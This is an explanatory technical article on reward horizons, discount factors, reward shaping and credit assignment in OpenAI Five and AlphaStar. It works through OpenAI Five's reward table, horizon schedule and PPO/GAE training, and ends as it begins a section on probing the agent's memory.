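# Reward horizons and data cost in the Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents

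## What a reward horizon is and why long games were expected to be hard

OpenAI built OpenAI Five and DeepMind built AlphaStar using reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its neural network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. OpenAI Five played Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II the same year. Both games last tens of minutes and take thousands of decisions, but the result that matters, a win or a loss, comes only at the end. To deal with this delay, OpenAI Five started from random weights and collected rewards for many events during play, whereas AlphaStar first imitated recordings of human games and then trained mainly on winning or losing.

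### The two games

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base and try to destroy the "ancient", a structure inside the enemy's base. Each player controls one hero and gathers gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. Players can see only the ground near their own team's units and buildings, so they must infer what the other side is doing. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a game usually lasts about 45 minutes. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame. Each of these decision points, called a timestep, covers 0.133 seconds of game time, and an episode (one complete game) has about 20,000 of them. For comparison, the paper gives 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go. An earlier post by OpenAI (2018) gave 40 for chess, presumably counting a move by each side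 as one. Comparing these counts somewhat overstates the gap, because most Dota 2 actions, such as sending a hero a few paces across the map, matter little individually, while almost every move in chess or Go is strategic.

The most popular competitive form of StarCraft II has two players. Each collects minerals and gas, constructs production buildings, raises an army, and tries to win by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) presented the version of the game that DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, had prepared for research. Games last from a few minutes to an hour. Players see only the parts of the map where they have units and must send scouts to learn the rest. The game updates 22.4 times a second at the faster setting. The first DeepMind agents acted on every eighth frame, or roughly 180 times a minute, so they took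 about 3,600 actions in a twenty-minute game, choosing each from about 10⁸ possibilities.

### Credit assignment

Suppose that in the third minute of a StarCraft II game, a player spends scarce minerals on a second base instead of soldiers. The extra income pays for a bigger army, which wins the deciding battle in the twenty-third minute. The player takes about 3,600 actions between choosing the base and winning the battle. Some of them helped, many made no difference, and a few were probably blunders, but the reward for winning is a single number that covers them all. Working out which actions contributed to the win is called the credit assignment problem.

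A crude learner could make every action in a won game more likely and every action in a lost game less likely. This works on average, because a good early choice turns up in more wins than losses, but the signal is noisy. Suppose building a second base raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. Detecting a difference that small at two standard errors takes about 20,000 games with the base and 20,000 without it. At 45 minutes a game, that is more than three years of continuous play to evaluate one decision. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at the institute Epoch, notes that, in theory, the variance of the learning signal grows with the time horizon, and that a learner needs proportionally more samples to reduce it.

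### Discount factor, reward horizon and half-life

Designers usually limit how far into the future the learner has to look. At each timestep the agent tries to maximise a weighted sum of the rewards to come,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. A reward k timesteps away counts for γᵏ of its face value. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the agent behaves roughly as if it counted that many timesteps in full and ignored the rest. Multiplying by the length of a timestep, T, turns the count into game time and gives the reward horizon:

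H = T / (1 − γ)

Berner and colleagues use the horizon H as a proxy for how far back their agent could assign credit. OpenAI's 2018 post instead reports the half-life, which is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. A half-life is about 0.69 H, so for the same setting the horizon is almost one and a half times the half-life, and comparisons between papers can easily mix up the two. For a timestep of 0.133 seconds, the values are as follows.

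| γ | Timesteps, 1/(1 − γ) | Reward horizon H | Half-life | Weight of a reward 20 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 500 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | about 0.00000002 |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 7.4 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.07 |
| 0.99995 | 20,000 | 44 minutes | 31 minutes | 0.64 |

The first two values are the ends of the range over which OpenAI varied γ during its 2018 training run. The third is a hypothetical value that would extend the horizon to a whole game. Between the first row and the second, γ rises by less than 0.002, and a reward twenty minutes away goes from practically nothing to 7% of its value. So with H at 7.4 minutes, rewards well beyond the horizon still count slightly. A larger γ also brings in more rewards that the present action did not cause, which adds more of the noise that made the second base so hard to judge.

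### Shaped and sparse rewards

Another remedy is to reward the agent sooner. Vinyals and colleagues offered two rewards for StarCraft II. The sparse reward is given only when the game ends, and is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The other is the change at each step in the score that Blizzard shows players on the final screen, which adds up the player's current resources, researched upgrades, and living units and buildings. This score rises as soon as the player mines resources and falls as soon as a unit is lost. Rewards like this for intermediate events, such as gaining gold or destroying a tower, are called shaped rewards when designers add them to the reward for winning.

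Shaping gives the agent reward sooner but may change which strategy is best. Vinyals and colleagues write that the Blizzard score correlates with winning only "to some extent", and an agent that hoards minerals behind a wall could score well without ever attacking. One form of shaping avoids this problem. It gives every position s a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward on each move from s to s′. Over an episode, the discounted bonuses cancel, leaving only the terms for the first and last positions. If finished games all score zero, the total bonus is the same whatever the agent does, so the best strategy does not change. Berner and colleagues modelled OpenAI Five's rewards loosely on this idea and acknowledge that its guarantees did not carry over.

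### Value functions and bootstrapping

Even without intermediate rewards, an agent can learn from a decision before the game ends. Alongside the part of the network that picks actions, both agents trained a value function, which is the network's estimate of future reward from the current state. Once that estimate is reasonably accurate, the agent can train on a later value estimate instead of waiting for the outcome, a method called bootstrapping.

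Take a game with three decisions: an opening, a midgame and a final battle. The only reward is 1 for winning, γ is 0.9, and all value estimates start at zero. After each game the learner sets the estimate for every state to the reward it received on leaving that state, plus 0.9 times the old estimate for the state that came next. Suppose it wins three games in a row.

| | Opening | Midgame | Final battle |
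|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After game 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After game 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After game 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Credit for the win moves back one decision per game. (A real learner takes only a small step toward each new figure and averages over losses too, so credit moves back more slowly.) In the fourth game the agent tries a different opening, which leads to a midgame position that it already values at 0.2. The estimate for the opening was 0.81 and the new evidence is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, a drop of 0.63. The agent can lower its estimate for the opening right away, before the final battle.

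OpenAI Five had practical reasons to learn from segments of unfinished games. Its training games ran at about half speed and could take up to two hours. Early in the project, the machines played each game to the end before sending its data for training, and by then the data could be several hours and thousands of network updates old. Berner and colleagues report that learning from it was "often useless or destructive". In the final system, the machines sent a segment every 256 timesteps, or 34 seconds of play. A 45-minute game makes about eighty segments, and only the last contains the result. The team also trained a side output of the network to predict the chance of winning. They labelled the last segment 1 or 0 for a win or loss, and every other segment with the network's own prediction at the end of that segment. They found that this gave a reasonably calibrated and accurate predictor,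 even though information about the outcome had to pass backward through all the segments.

The main training signal depended even more on value estimates. At every timestep the algorithm computes a prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one. It then credits an action with the prediction errors that follow, multiplying the weight by 0.95γ for each timestep of delay. After 20 timesteps, which is under three seconds, the weight is down to about a third. An action's effects minutes later can therefore influence its credit almost only through the value function, when the action leads to states that the network has already learned to rate highly or poorly. If those ratings are wrong, the training signal will be wrong too.

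### The expectation that long horizons would need new methods

Researchers already had a way to credit an early decision for a late result, but few expected it to work over thousands of timesteps. In June 2018 OpenAI wrote that researchers in the field, itself included, had mostly thought that existing algorithms could not cope with such long horizons and that somebody would first have to invent a basically different method, perhaps a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning. In a hierarchical system, one part of the agent chooses a subgoal, such as taking a tower, and another works out the individual actions. If each subgoal lasted 30 seconds, a Dota 2 game would contain 90 high-level decisions, about as many as the moves in a chess game, and credit for the result would have to pass back through far fewer steps.

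Earlier results made it reasonable to expect long games to be hard. In OpenAI's comparison of half-lives, the longest in the paper that introduced PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, is 0.5 seconds, and the figure for Rainbow, another well-known method, is 4.4 seconds. *Observe and Look Further* had reached 46 seconds. A half-life of five minutes is 600 times the PPO figure. In DeepMind's first attempts at StarCraft II, the standard agents of Vinyals and colleagues learned to play about as well as a novice on small exercises that isolate one part of the game, but they made no significant progress on the full game. That failure is weaker evidence about horizons than it looks, because the full game also adds hidden information and a far larger choice of actions, and nobody had varied the delay by itself.

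OpenAI concluded that it had underrated existing algorithms, at least "when they're run at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring". This claim about what is possible leaves open whether a hierarchical method would have needed less training. The older intuition has some support from recent work on language models. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that more steps make it harder to find the decisions that mattered, and that training became more stable when steps were bundled into higher-level actions or the goal was split into subgoals.

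### Effective horizon length

How much a long horizon costs became a question for forecasters as well. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, one capable of speeding up economic growth about tenfold. Her formula is

training computation = F × H × KPᵃ

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of experience at human speed. P is its number of parameters. The last term gives the number of separate learning opportunities a model of that size needs, using constants K and a that she fits to existing systems. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds each opportunity takes. It differs from the reward horizon above, though both are written H.

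Cotra defines effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process before we can tell, with a given confidence, whether a small change to the model improved or worsened its performance. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the passage, which also says that the horizon is lengthened by sparse or noisy feedback, consequences that take long to play out, chance, and rare but important situations. Because noise lengthens it, the effective horizon could in principle exceed the length of an episode, as the 40,000 games for the second base suggest. Good intermediate feedback could make it much shorter than an episode.

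One of Cotra's examples shows how strongly H affects the estimated cost. A model that learns new video games as fast as a person does might need an hour of play before anyone could tell whether a change had helped, so H is 3,600 seconds. With 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and three billion parameters, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or $200 million at the price she assumes. If a minute of play were enough, the same model would cost a little over $3 million. The formula assumes that compute is proportional to H, an assumption that *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) later examined on a toy task. For a transformative system, Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and she called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

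She also saw reasons why a long task might have a short effective horizon. Human demonstrations can replace distant rewards with immediate ones. The long-range part of a skill may also be simple to learn. In her toy example, an agent must learn to operate a complicated body, with feedback after one timestep, and to keep walking left, which is rewarded after 10,000 timesteps. If only one learning example in a thousand concerns the direction, the average wait for feedback is about 11 timesteps. Cotra thought Dota 2 might be a partial real-world example. She estimated that a game lasted about 20 minutes, less than half of OpenAI's figure, and that the agent's horizon was about two minutes. She suggested that the agent's superb close combat had made up for its mediocre overall strategy.

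In a game like Dota 2, H has at least three candidate values under this definition. If only the final result can show whether a change helped, H is the whole game, or 2,700 seconds. If rewards beyond the discount horizon hardly affect what the agent learns, H is closer to 444 seconds, taking γ = 0.9997. If the agent learns mostly from gold, kills and value estimates that respond within moments, H may be about three seconds. The amount of training required differs by a factor of 900 between the first value and the last. The definition alone does not determine which is right, because that depends on how quickly the agent received useful feedback during training.

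## OpenAI Five: hand-built rewards and a horizon of minutes

OpenAI Five started from random weights and did not learn from human games, so it had no imitation pretraining, a first stage of supervised training in which a network learns to predict what human players did. It learned by playing against current and earlier versions of itself. According to OpenAI's 2018 description, the heroes in such a run at first wander aimlessly around the map. After several hours they collect gold and fight over the middle of the map, and after several days they follow basic human strategies.

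When both teams wander, which one wins depends little on any hero's choices. The designers therefore added rewards for achievements smaller than winning. They began training with a reward horizon of a minute and later lengthened it to fourteen minutes.

### Decisions left to scripts

OpenAI Five used data from human games only to vary the items that heroes bought during training, not as examples of how people play. A program altered the list of items each hero would buy, deleting some and inserting others in proportion to how often human players buy them for that hero. Berner and colleagues did this to prepare the agent for opponents with varied equipment.

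Human knowledge also entered through hand-written rules. Scripts made four kinds of decision:

- which of a hero's four abilities to improve as it gained levels;
- which items to buy, following a set order for each hero, with a standing supply of consumables such as healing items;
- which six items to carry ready for use and which to leave in the backpack;
- how to steer the courier, a unit that brings purchases from the shop.

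Saving for an expensive item is one of the longer plans in Dota 2, because a hero may collect gold for several minutes before buying the item and benefit only in later fights. OpenAI Five had to learn how to earn the gold and use the item, but people had scripted which items to buy. Its victories are therefore not evidence that it could have learned to choose items from distant rewards. In a Reddit question session in April 2019, the developer FakePsyho said that experiments with learned item choices had looked promising but that the team ran out of time to use them. Another team member, nadipity, said they had chosen the scripted purchases partly by trying alternatives and comparing the agent's win rates.

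Handing a decision from a script to the network was risky because the agent might use a new action badly at first, learn never to take it, and so never discover the rare situations in which it helps. Buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return at once, caused a different problem. The network initially used it worse than the script had, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both teammates and opponents misused it. The team solved this by letting the network control buyback in a growing share of games, from none to all. The agent learned to swap items about as well as the script did, but the team took item swapping out before the match against the world champions because training had become unstable and they suspected the newest actions.

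### What the agent earned reward for

Members of the team wrote the reward function at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes afterwards. The table lists its main entries. Creeps are small computer-controlled soldiers that march toward the enemy base, and barracks are buildings whose destruction strengthens the attacking team's creeps. A "team" reward goes in full to each of the five heroes, and a "solo" reward goes to one.

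| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Enemy ancient losing all its health | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on its position | Team |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | Solo |
| Gaining a unit of experience | 0.002 | Solo |
| Dying | −1 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep | −0.16 | Solo |
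| Restoring all of one's health | 2 | Solo |
| Restoring all of one's mana, which powers abilities | 0.75 | Solo |

The reward function penalizes killing an enemy hero because the kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. For the same reason, it penalizes the killing blow on a creep, which brings the total reward for that blow down to about 0.4.

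Much of the reward arrives in small pieces. An attacking team earns two-thirds of a building's reward gradually as the building loses health, and the remaining third when it falls. Knocking a tenth off the health of a 2.25-point tower therefore earns 0.15 immediately. Hero health is also scored continuously, and each loss matters more when the hero is nearly dead. A hero with a fraction x of its full health scores x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴, so losing the first tenth lowers the score by about 0.10 and losing the last tenth lowers it by about 0.44. The agent can therefore learn to retreat from a fight without waiting to find out whether a death would have lost the game.

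Hand-built rewards also led to mistakes. An early version contained a bug that heavily penalised a hero for reaching level 25. OpenAI found and fixed the bug only after that version had beaten amateur teams.

### Adjusting for opponents, the clock and teammates

Before using these rewards for training, the system subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's own. If one team destroys a tower worth 2.25, each of its heroes gains 2.25 and each opponent loses 2.25. This gives the defenders an immediate reason to save the tower, even though the table contains no reward for defending. The subtraction also cancels equal gains, so two teams can't both score by avoiding each other and collecting gold indefinitely.

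Another adjustment dealt with the growing strength of heroes. A hero that struggles to kill one creep in the opening can kill several with one stroke late in the game, so late play produces much more reward. To keep the opening from being swamped, the system multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T/10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. Gold keeps 60% of its original value at minute 10, 36% at minute 20 and about 10% at minute 45. The reward for winning stays at 5. Early in the game 833 units of gold carry as much reward as a win, before any discounting for delay, and at minute 45 it takes about 8,300.

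The last adjustment shared rewards among teammates. Five copies of the same network control the five heroes, and when the team does well, each copy has to learn whether its own hero contributed. The designers controlled the degree of sharing with a number τ between 0 and 1, which they named team spirit. If ρᵢ is what hero i earned individually and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

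If one hero collects 100 gold, worth a reward of 0.6, and the others earn nothing, that hero keeps the whole reward at τ = 0. At τ = 0.3 it receives 0.456 and each teammate receives 0.036, and at τ = 1 all five receive 0.12. The total is the same in every case. Under full sharing, a point of team reward is worth five times as much to the team as a point of solo reward, because every hero already receives team rewards in full.

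OpenAI ultimately wanted τ = 1, since all five heroes win or lose together. Early in training, however, sharing often rewards a hero for something a teammate did, which hides the effects of the hero's own actions. In small experiments on early training, agents below a TrueSkill of about 125 learned fastest with no sharing. (TrueSkill is a rating on which random play scores 0 and a simple scripted agent about 105.) At ratings of 150 and 175, τ = 0.5 did best. The final run raised τ from 0.3 to 1.

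Irpan (2018), a commentator outside OpenAI, had expected the heroes to need some communication, such as a report of each teammate's latest actions. He pointed out that only team spirit directly encouraged them to cooperate. But the five copies saw almost the same information about the game, and the final design also pooled part of their processed observations, so each hero had a good basis for anticipating the others.

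### Why shaping could change the best strategy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping rewards leave the optimal strategy unchanged if the bonuses cancel over a game. They also proved that any other added reward may make a worse strategy optimal unless more is known about the task. For example, an early bicycle-riding agent that was rewarded for progress toward a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the same reward repeatedly.

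OpenAI Five's rewards do not have the required cancelling form. A hero that gains 1,000 gold in the opening receives 6 points. Under the cancelling form, it would then lose a fraction 1 − γ of those 6 points at every timestep and the full 6 at the end of the game. After discounting, these losses would cancel the gain, so gold would be worth having only if it helped to win. OpenAI Five kept the 6 points even if it later lost the gold. The clock factor also prevents cancellation. A hero that fills its mana at minute 5 and spends it at minute 15 gains 0.58 points and loses only 0.35.

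Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note that the 1999 guarantee concerns a single agent in a Markov decision process, a task in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Dota 2 has ten heroes, and neither side sees the whole map, so the original proof would not have covered OpenAI Five directly even if its rewards had taken the right form. Subtracting the enemy's rewards removes the incentive for both teams to farm without fighting, but it does not stop one team from preferring more gold to a faster or safer win.

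At one stage the agent tended to keep its five heroes together on a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and fight whoever came. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team gave up the resources on the other lanes. The designers responded by assigning each hero to a random subset of lanes during training and subtracting 0.15 points from a hero's reward for every second it spent outside them. A later comparison found little benefit from the lane assignments, so the penalty may have been unnecessary by then.

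While debugging, a team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unmodified version, though the shaped reward stayed about the same. This was more direct evidence that winning more often did not always bring a higher reward. Berner and colleagues think training had not found the improvement because the reward hardly changed. They never worked out why zero was a special value for those parameters.

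OpenAI's choice was not unusual. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics also used simpler rewards that lack the guarantee. An imperfect reward that the agent can learn from within seconds can be more useful than a faithful one that takes far longer. But a skilled agent may keep improving its score in ways that no longer help it win.

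### Lengthening the horizon

With a short reward horizon, the agent attends mainly to rewards it can already learn to predict. Once it is competent, a longer horizon gives it an incentive to sacrifice gold now for a better position several minutes later. Berner and colleagues expected long-range planning in highly skilled agents but not in new ones, and they lengthened the horizon as training progressed.

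| Training run | Reward horizon H | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Run described in June 2018 | 67 seconds to 7.4 minutes | 46 seconds to 5 minutes |
| OpenAI Five, from 30 June 2018 | 60 seconds to 14 minutes | 42 seconds to 9.7 minutes |
| Rerun, 2019 | 3 to 6 minutes | 2.1 to 4.2 minutes |

The 2018 post and the later paper appear to disagree because the post gives half-lives while the paper gives horizons, and because they describe different runs. The post covers a run as of 6 June 2018, more than three weeks before the start of the run that produced the champion-beating agent. The starting values are practically the same, since the paper's 60-second horizon corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9978, which rounds to the post's 0.998. But OpenAI Five's final horizon was almost twice as long as the earlier run's.

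Rerun was a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch with the finished software. It began with a horizon of 180 seconds, and on about day 20 the team started raising it to 360. They had planned to go on to 840 seconds, or 14 minutes, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's skill before that step. Berner and colleagues conclude that the last increase was not important. They do not claim that either schedule was the best, because the runs were too expensive to repeat with different settings.

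OpenAI phased in each change over a day or more, usually one to three days in the original run and one to two in Rerun. A sudden change would have made the value function's estimates inaccurate. Doubling the horizon roughly doubles the future discounted reward for a side that steadily earns more than its opponents. If OpenAI had switched from 180 to 360 seconds all at once, the estimates for such a side would have been about half as large as they should be, and the prediction errors used for training would have been wrong until the network adjusted.

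### A future win against gold now

A worked example shows how much the horizon changed the agent's incentives. Consider a hero at the very start of a game that its team will win in 20 minutes, and leave aside the subtraction of enemy rewards and the sharing among teammates. With a horizon of H seconds, the reward for the win has a present value of about

5 × e^(−1200/H)

A unit of gold collected now is worth 0.006. Dividing the current value of the coming win by 0.006 gives the amount of gold that would be worth as much as the win. The last column shows the same calculation for a 45-minute game.

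| H | Present value of a win in 20 minutes | Equivalent gold now | Equivalent gold if the win is 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.00000001 | practically none | practically none |
| 180 seconds | 0.006 | 1 unit | practically none |
| 360 seconds | 0.18 | 30 units | 0.5 units |
| 840 seconds | 1.2 | 200 units | 33 units |

At a horizon of 180 seconds, a certain win 20 minutes away is worth one unit of gold, so the reward for winning gave the agent almost no direct reason to open the game well. It had to learn good openings from the rewards for gold, experience, survival and towers, to the extent that these lead to a win. At 840 seconds, the same win is worth 200 units of gold, enough to affect a close decision even in the opening.

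The two adjustments left aside would make winning count for more. Subtracting the enemy's reward makes a loss worth −5 points, so a win is 10 points better than a loss. Full team spirit divides the reward for one hero's gold by five. Together, the adjustments multiply the gold equivalents by ten, to about 10 units at a horizon of 180 seconds and 2,000 at 840 seconds.

The win also counts for more as the game nears its end. Three minutes before the end of the same 20-minute game, with H at 180 seconds, the win has a present value of 1.84. The clock factor has cut the reward for a unit of gold to 0.0025, so the win is worth about 730 units. An agent with a three-minute horizon can therefore learn to finish a game it has nearly won, while rewards for towers and other intermediate goals guide it through the earlier stages. At the start of a game, for example, a 2.25-point tower that will fall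 in three minutes is worth about 120 units of gold.

The clock factor has a side effect that the quoted horizons hide. Because a shaped reward shrinks by 40% for every ten minutes that pass, the agent has an additional reason to prefer it sooner. In effect the factor is a second discount, with a horizon of about 1,175 seconds. When combined with a nominal horizon of 840 seconds, it gives

1 / (1/840 + 1/1175) ≈ 490 seconds

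At the end of training, OpenAI Five's reward horizon was 14 minutes for the win but only about eight minutes for gold and towers. At the initial horizon of 60 seconds, the difference was negligible.

### How seconds of experience served a horizon of minutes

The horizon determines which future rewards count, but it does not explain how the agent could learn from them when most of the training calculation covered only a few seconds at a time.

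OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, for training. The team had also considered Q-learning, evolutionary methods and other algorithms early in the project, and PPO was the first to show progress. After a stretch of play, the algorithm calculates an advantage for each action, an estimate of how much better things went than the value function had predicted. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less probable. PPO limits how far it pushes. For an action with advantage A, it maximises the smaller of

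u × A and clip(u, 0.8, 1.2) × A

where u is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent played it, and "clip" holds u between 0.8 and 1.2. If a successful action had a probability of 10%, that piece of experience stops pushing once the probability reaches 12%. The agent needs fresh games to confirm that the action deserves more. PPO also receives a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, which the team cut to a tenth of its initial size as training advanced.

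Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, supplies A as a weighted sum of prediction errors δ:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ controls how much the algorithm relies on the value function. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual discounted rewards until the end minus the initial prediction. This is accurate on average but includes the noise of everything that happens afterwards. With λ = 0, the algorithm uses the actual reward for only one timestep and the value estimate for the rest. OpenAI set λ to 0.95 throughout, so the sum reaches about 1/(1 − λ) = 20 timesteps, or 2.7 seconds.

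Lengthening the reward horizon barely changes that reach. With γ included, it rises from 19.2 timesteps at a horizon of 60 seconds to 19.9 at 840 seconds, which adds about a tenth of a second of directly observed consequences. Almost all of the longer horizon's effect comes from changing what the value function learns to predict.

OpenAI Five used an LSTM, a network that passes an internal state from one timestep to the next. The state carried over throughout a game, so the agent could in principle retain information for many minutes. During training, however, the algorithm traced errors back through only 16 timesteps, or 2.1 seconds, so it could not directly train the network to store a fact that would be useful only a minute later. The designers reduced the need for memory by including some history in the observations. For example, when an enemy hero disappeared from view, the network still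 received the hero's last known data and the time since the hero was last seen.

| Time scale | Timesteps | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.133 seconds |
| Training of memory | 16 | 2.1 seconds |
| Direct reach of the advantage estimate | about 20 | 2.7 seconds |
| Segment of play sent for training | 256 | 34 seconds |
| Reward horizon | 450 to 6,300 | 60 seconds to 14 minutes |
| Typical game | about 20,000 | 45 minutes |

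Sending data in 34-second segments cost little accuracy, because an error 256 timesteps later would have had a weight of only about two millionths.

Suppose a hero early in the game can keep killing creeps or join its teammates for an attack on a tower. Joining costs it 40 gold, or 0.24 points, over the next few seconds. It also raises the chance that a 2.25-point tower will fall in a minute's time from 20% to 50%. At a horizon of 180 seconds, that improvement has a present value of about

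0.3 × 2.25 × e^(−60/180) ≈ 0.48

The tower will fall far too late for its reward to enter the advantage estimate directly. But if the value function has learned that a gathered team often takes a tower, its estimate rises by up to 0.48 as the hero approaches the group. The move then has a positive advantage of about 0.24, and PPO makes it more likely. At a horizon of 60 seconds, the rise is only 0.25, and the two choices are almost equal. If the value function has not yet learned that a gathered team often takes a tower, only the lost gold affects the advantage, and PPO discourages the move at any horizon.

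Divine Rapier is a powerful Dota 2 weapon that drops when its owner dies, and either team can then pick it up. When agents in Rerun began to use it, both their reward and their TrueSkill fell. The agent resumed improving after OpenAI banned the item. Berner and colleagues suspect that sudden transfers of such a valuable item between heroes made rewards too variable for the network to learn reliable value estimates. The original OpenAI Five had coped with the weapon, and they attribute this to its not encountering the Rapier until team spirit had reached 1.

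## Tests of whether the Dota 2 agent looked minutes ahead

OpenAI Five had a reward horizon of 14 minutes by the end of training, but this did not guarantee that the agent had learned to act for distant rewards. If the value function had failed to predict those rewards, the longer horizon would only have added noise. OpenAI ran one experiment on the horizon and two in which the agent received no shaped rewards. Members of the team also trained small networks to predict the agent's next targets from its memory, and tested the agent in matches against people, including the world champions.

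### Resuming training at longer horizons

Berner and colleagues started with a skilled agent they had trained at a horizon of 180 seconds (γ = 0.9993). They resumed its training at several horizons and measured how often each resulting agent beat the original. One agent continued at 180 seconds as a control for the effect of extra training.

Agents with longer horizons won more often. The gains shrank as horizons grew longer but continued up to the longest tested, 6 to 12 minutes. Berner and colleagues conclude that training could assign credit accurately over long time scales and produce actions that maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes away.

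The first conclusion is well supported, because the benefit of counting distant rewards must have outweighed the added noise. The control also shows that extra training alone does not explain the gain.

The second conclusion is less certain because a longer horizon also gives more weight to rewards only a few minutes away. The table shows the weight of a reward at three delays.

| Delay | H = 3 minutes | H = 6 minutes | H = 12 minutes |
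|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 3 minutes | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 10 minutes | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

Lengthening the horizon from 3 to 12 minutes doubles the weight of a reward three minutes away. An agent might win more games because of that change alone, for instance by giving up some gold to prepare an attack that takes a tower three minutes later, even if it learned nothing from rewards ten minutes away. The diminishing returns from longer horizons fit this explanation, since each doubling of the horizon adds less weight to a reward three minutes away. They would also appear if very distant rewards mattered but the value function predicted them poorly.

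The experiment also does not measure how much training data a long horizon requires. The starting agent already knew how to fight, gather gold and take towers, and its value function only had to extend predictions it could already make. Berner and colleagues did not train a new agent from random weights at each horizon, so they could not compare how many games each would need to reach the same skill. Researchers later made that comparison on much simpler tasks.

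Rerun, the later agent whose horizon never exceeded six minutes, eventually won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. This gives some further support for diminishing returns from longer horizons, but the comparison isn't clean because Rerun also had the final rules and network design from the beginning.

### Training on wins and losses alone

If the agent could assign credit over many minutes, it might be able to learn without shaped rewards. OpenAI tried training without them twice, in two versions of the game with separate rating scales.

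The earlier experiment used the much simpler one-against-one game. OpenAI normally gave its agent for this game shaped rewards for kills and for killing blows on creeps. When the team rewarded it only for winning or losing, it learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress levelled off for a time in the middle of training instead of following the usual smooth curve. It reached a TrueSkill of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one agent. The run used 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors, compared with the 128,000 cores and 256 graphics processors that OpenAI was using for the five-hero game.

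For the five-against-five game, Berner and colleagues removed the shaped rewards and lengthened the horizon to one hour. The comparison agent kept its shaped rewards and a 180-second horizon, with all other settings the same. The longer horizon was practically unavoidable because a win 20 minutes away keeps only 0.1% of its value with a 180-second horizon, compared with 72% with a one-hour horizon.

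The agent reached a TrueSkill of 155 and consistently beat OpenAI's hand-written bot, which rates about 105. Berner and colleagues found this surprising. But the agent needed far more experience than the one trained with shaped rewards, and it was still a long way from professional play. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions rated 254, which is 99 points higher. That is about twelve times the 8.3-point gap that corresponds to an 80% win rate.

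An agent starting from random weights learned to play a game of about 20,000 timesteps with some competence, using only the game's result as a reward. Self-play probably made this easier because every finished game has a winner, so the agent has successes to learn from even when both teams play badly. A robot rewarded only for assembling an engine might never succeed by chance, and would then have nothing to learn from.

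Berner and colleagues watched some of the games and thought that the agent played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. Bootstrapping would produce that pattern, since credit for a win reaches the late positions first. More training might have improved the agent's openings, but how much it would have needed is unknown. Because the reward and the horizon changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects on the slowdown.

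### A better player with the same reward

In the accident described earlier, zeroing 128 learned parameters raised the agent's win rate to about 55% but hardly changed its shaped reward. This was the clearest sign that the shaped reward could fail to track winning.

The parameters were left over from an abandoned idea. Early in training, the team randomly picked the degree of reward sharing for each game from four values. They indicated which value applied by giving the network one of four lists of 128 learned numbers. They soon stopped varying the value, but their tools could not easily remove parameters from a network in training, so the network kept receiving one of the lists as a constant input. Its next layer already had a constant term that could do the same job, and the team expected the extra list to be harmless.

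After finding that setting the numbers to zero improved the agent, Berner and colleagues tried changing them in other random directions, and the agent always got worse. That is normal for a trained network, but it was strange that training had not already set them to zero.

The improvement was small, roughly one TrueSkill point, and a single unexplained accident isn't enough to tell how often the agent missed others like it. But the improvement matters for the horizon experiment because Berner and colleagues measured wins, so the longer horizon did improve the agent's play. If they had measured only reward, the agents with longer horizons might just have become better at collecting gold and experience.

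### Predictions read from the agent's memory

Another way to look for plans is to check whether the network's internal state contains information about what the agent will do next. OpenAI trained several predictors to do this, starting with the one that estimates the chance of winning.

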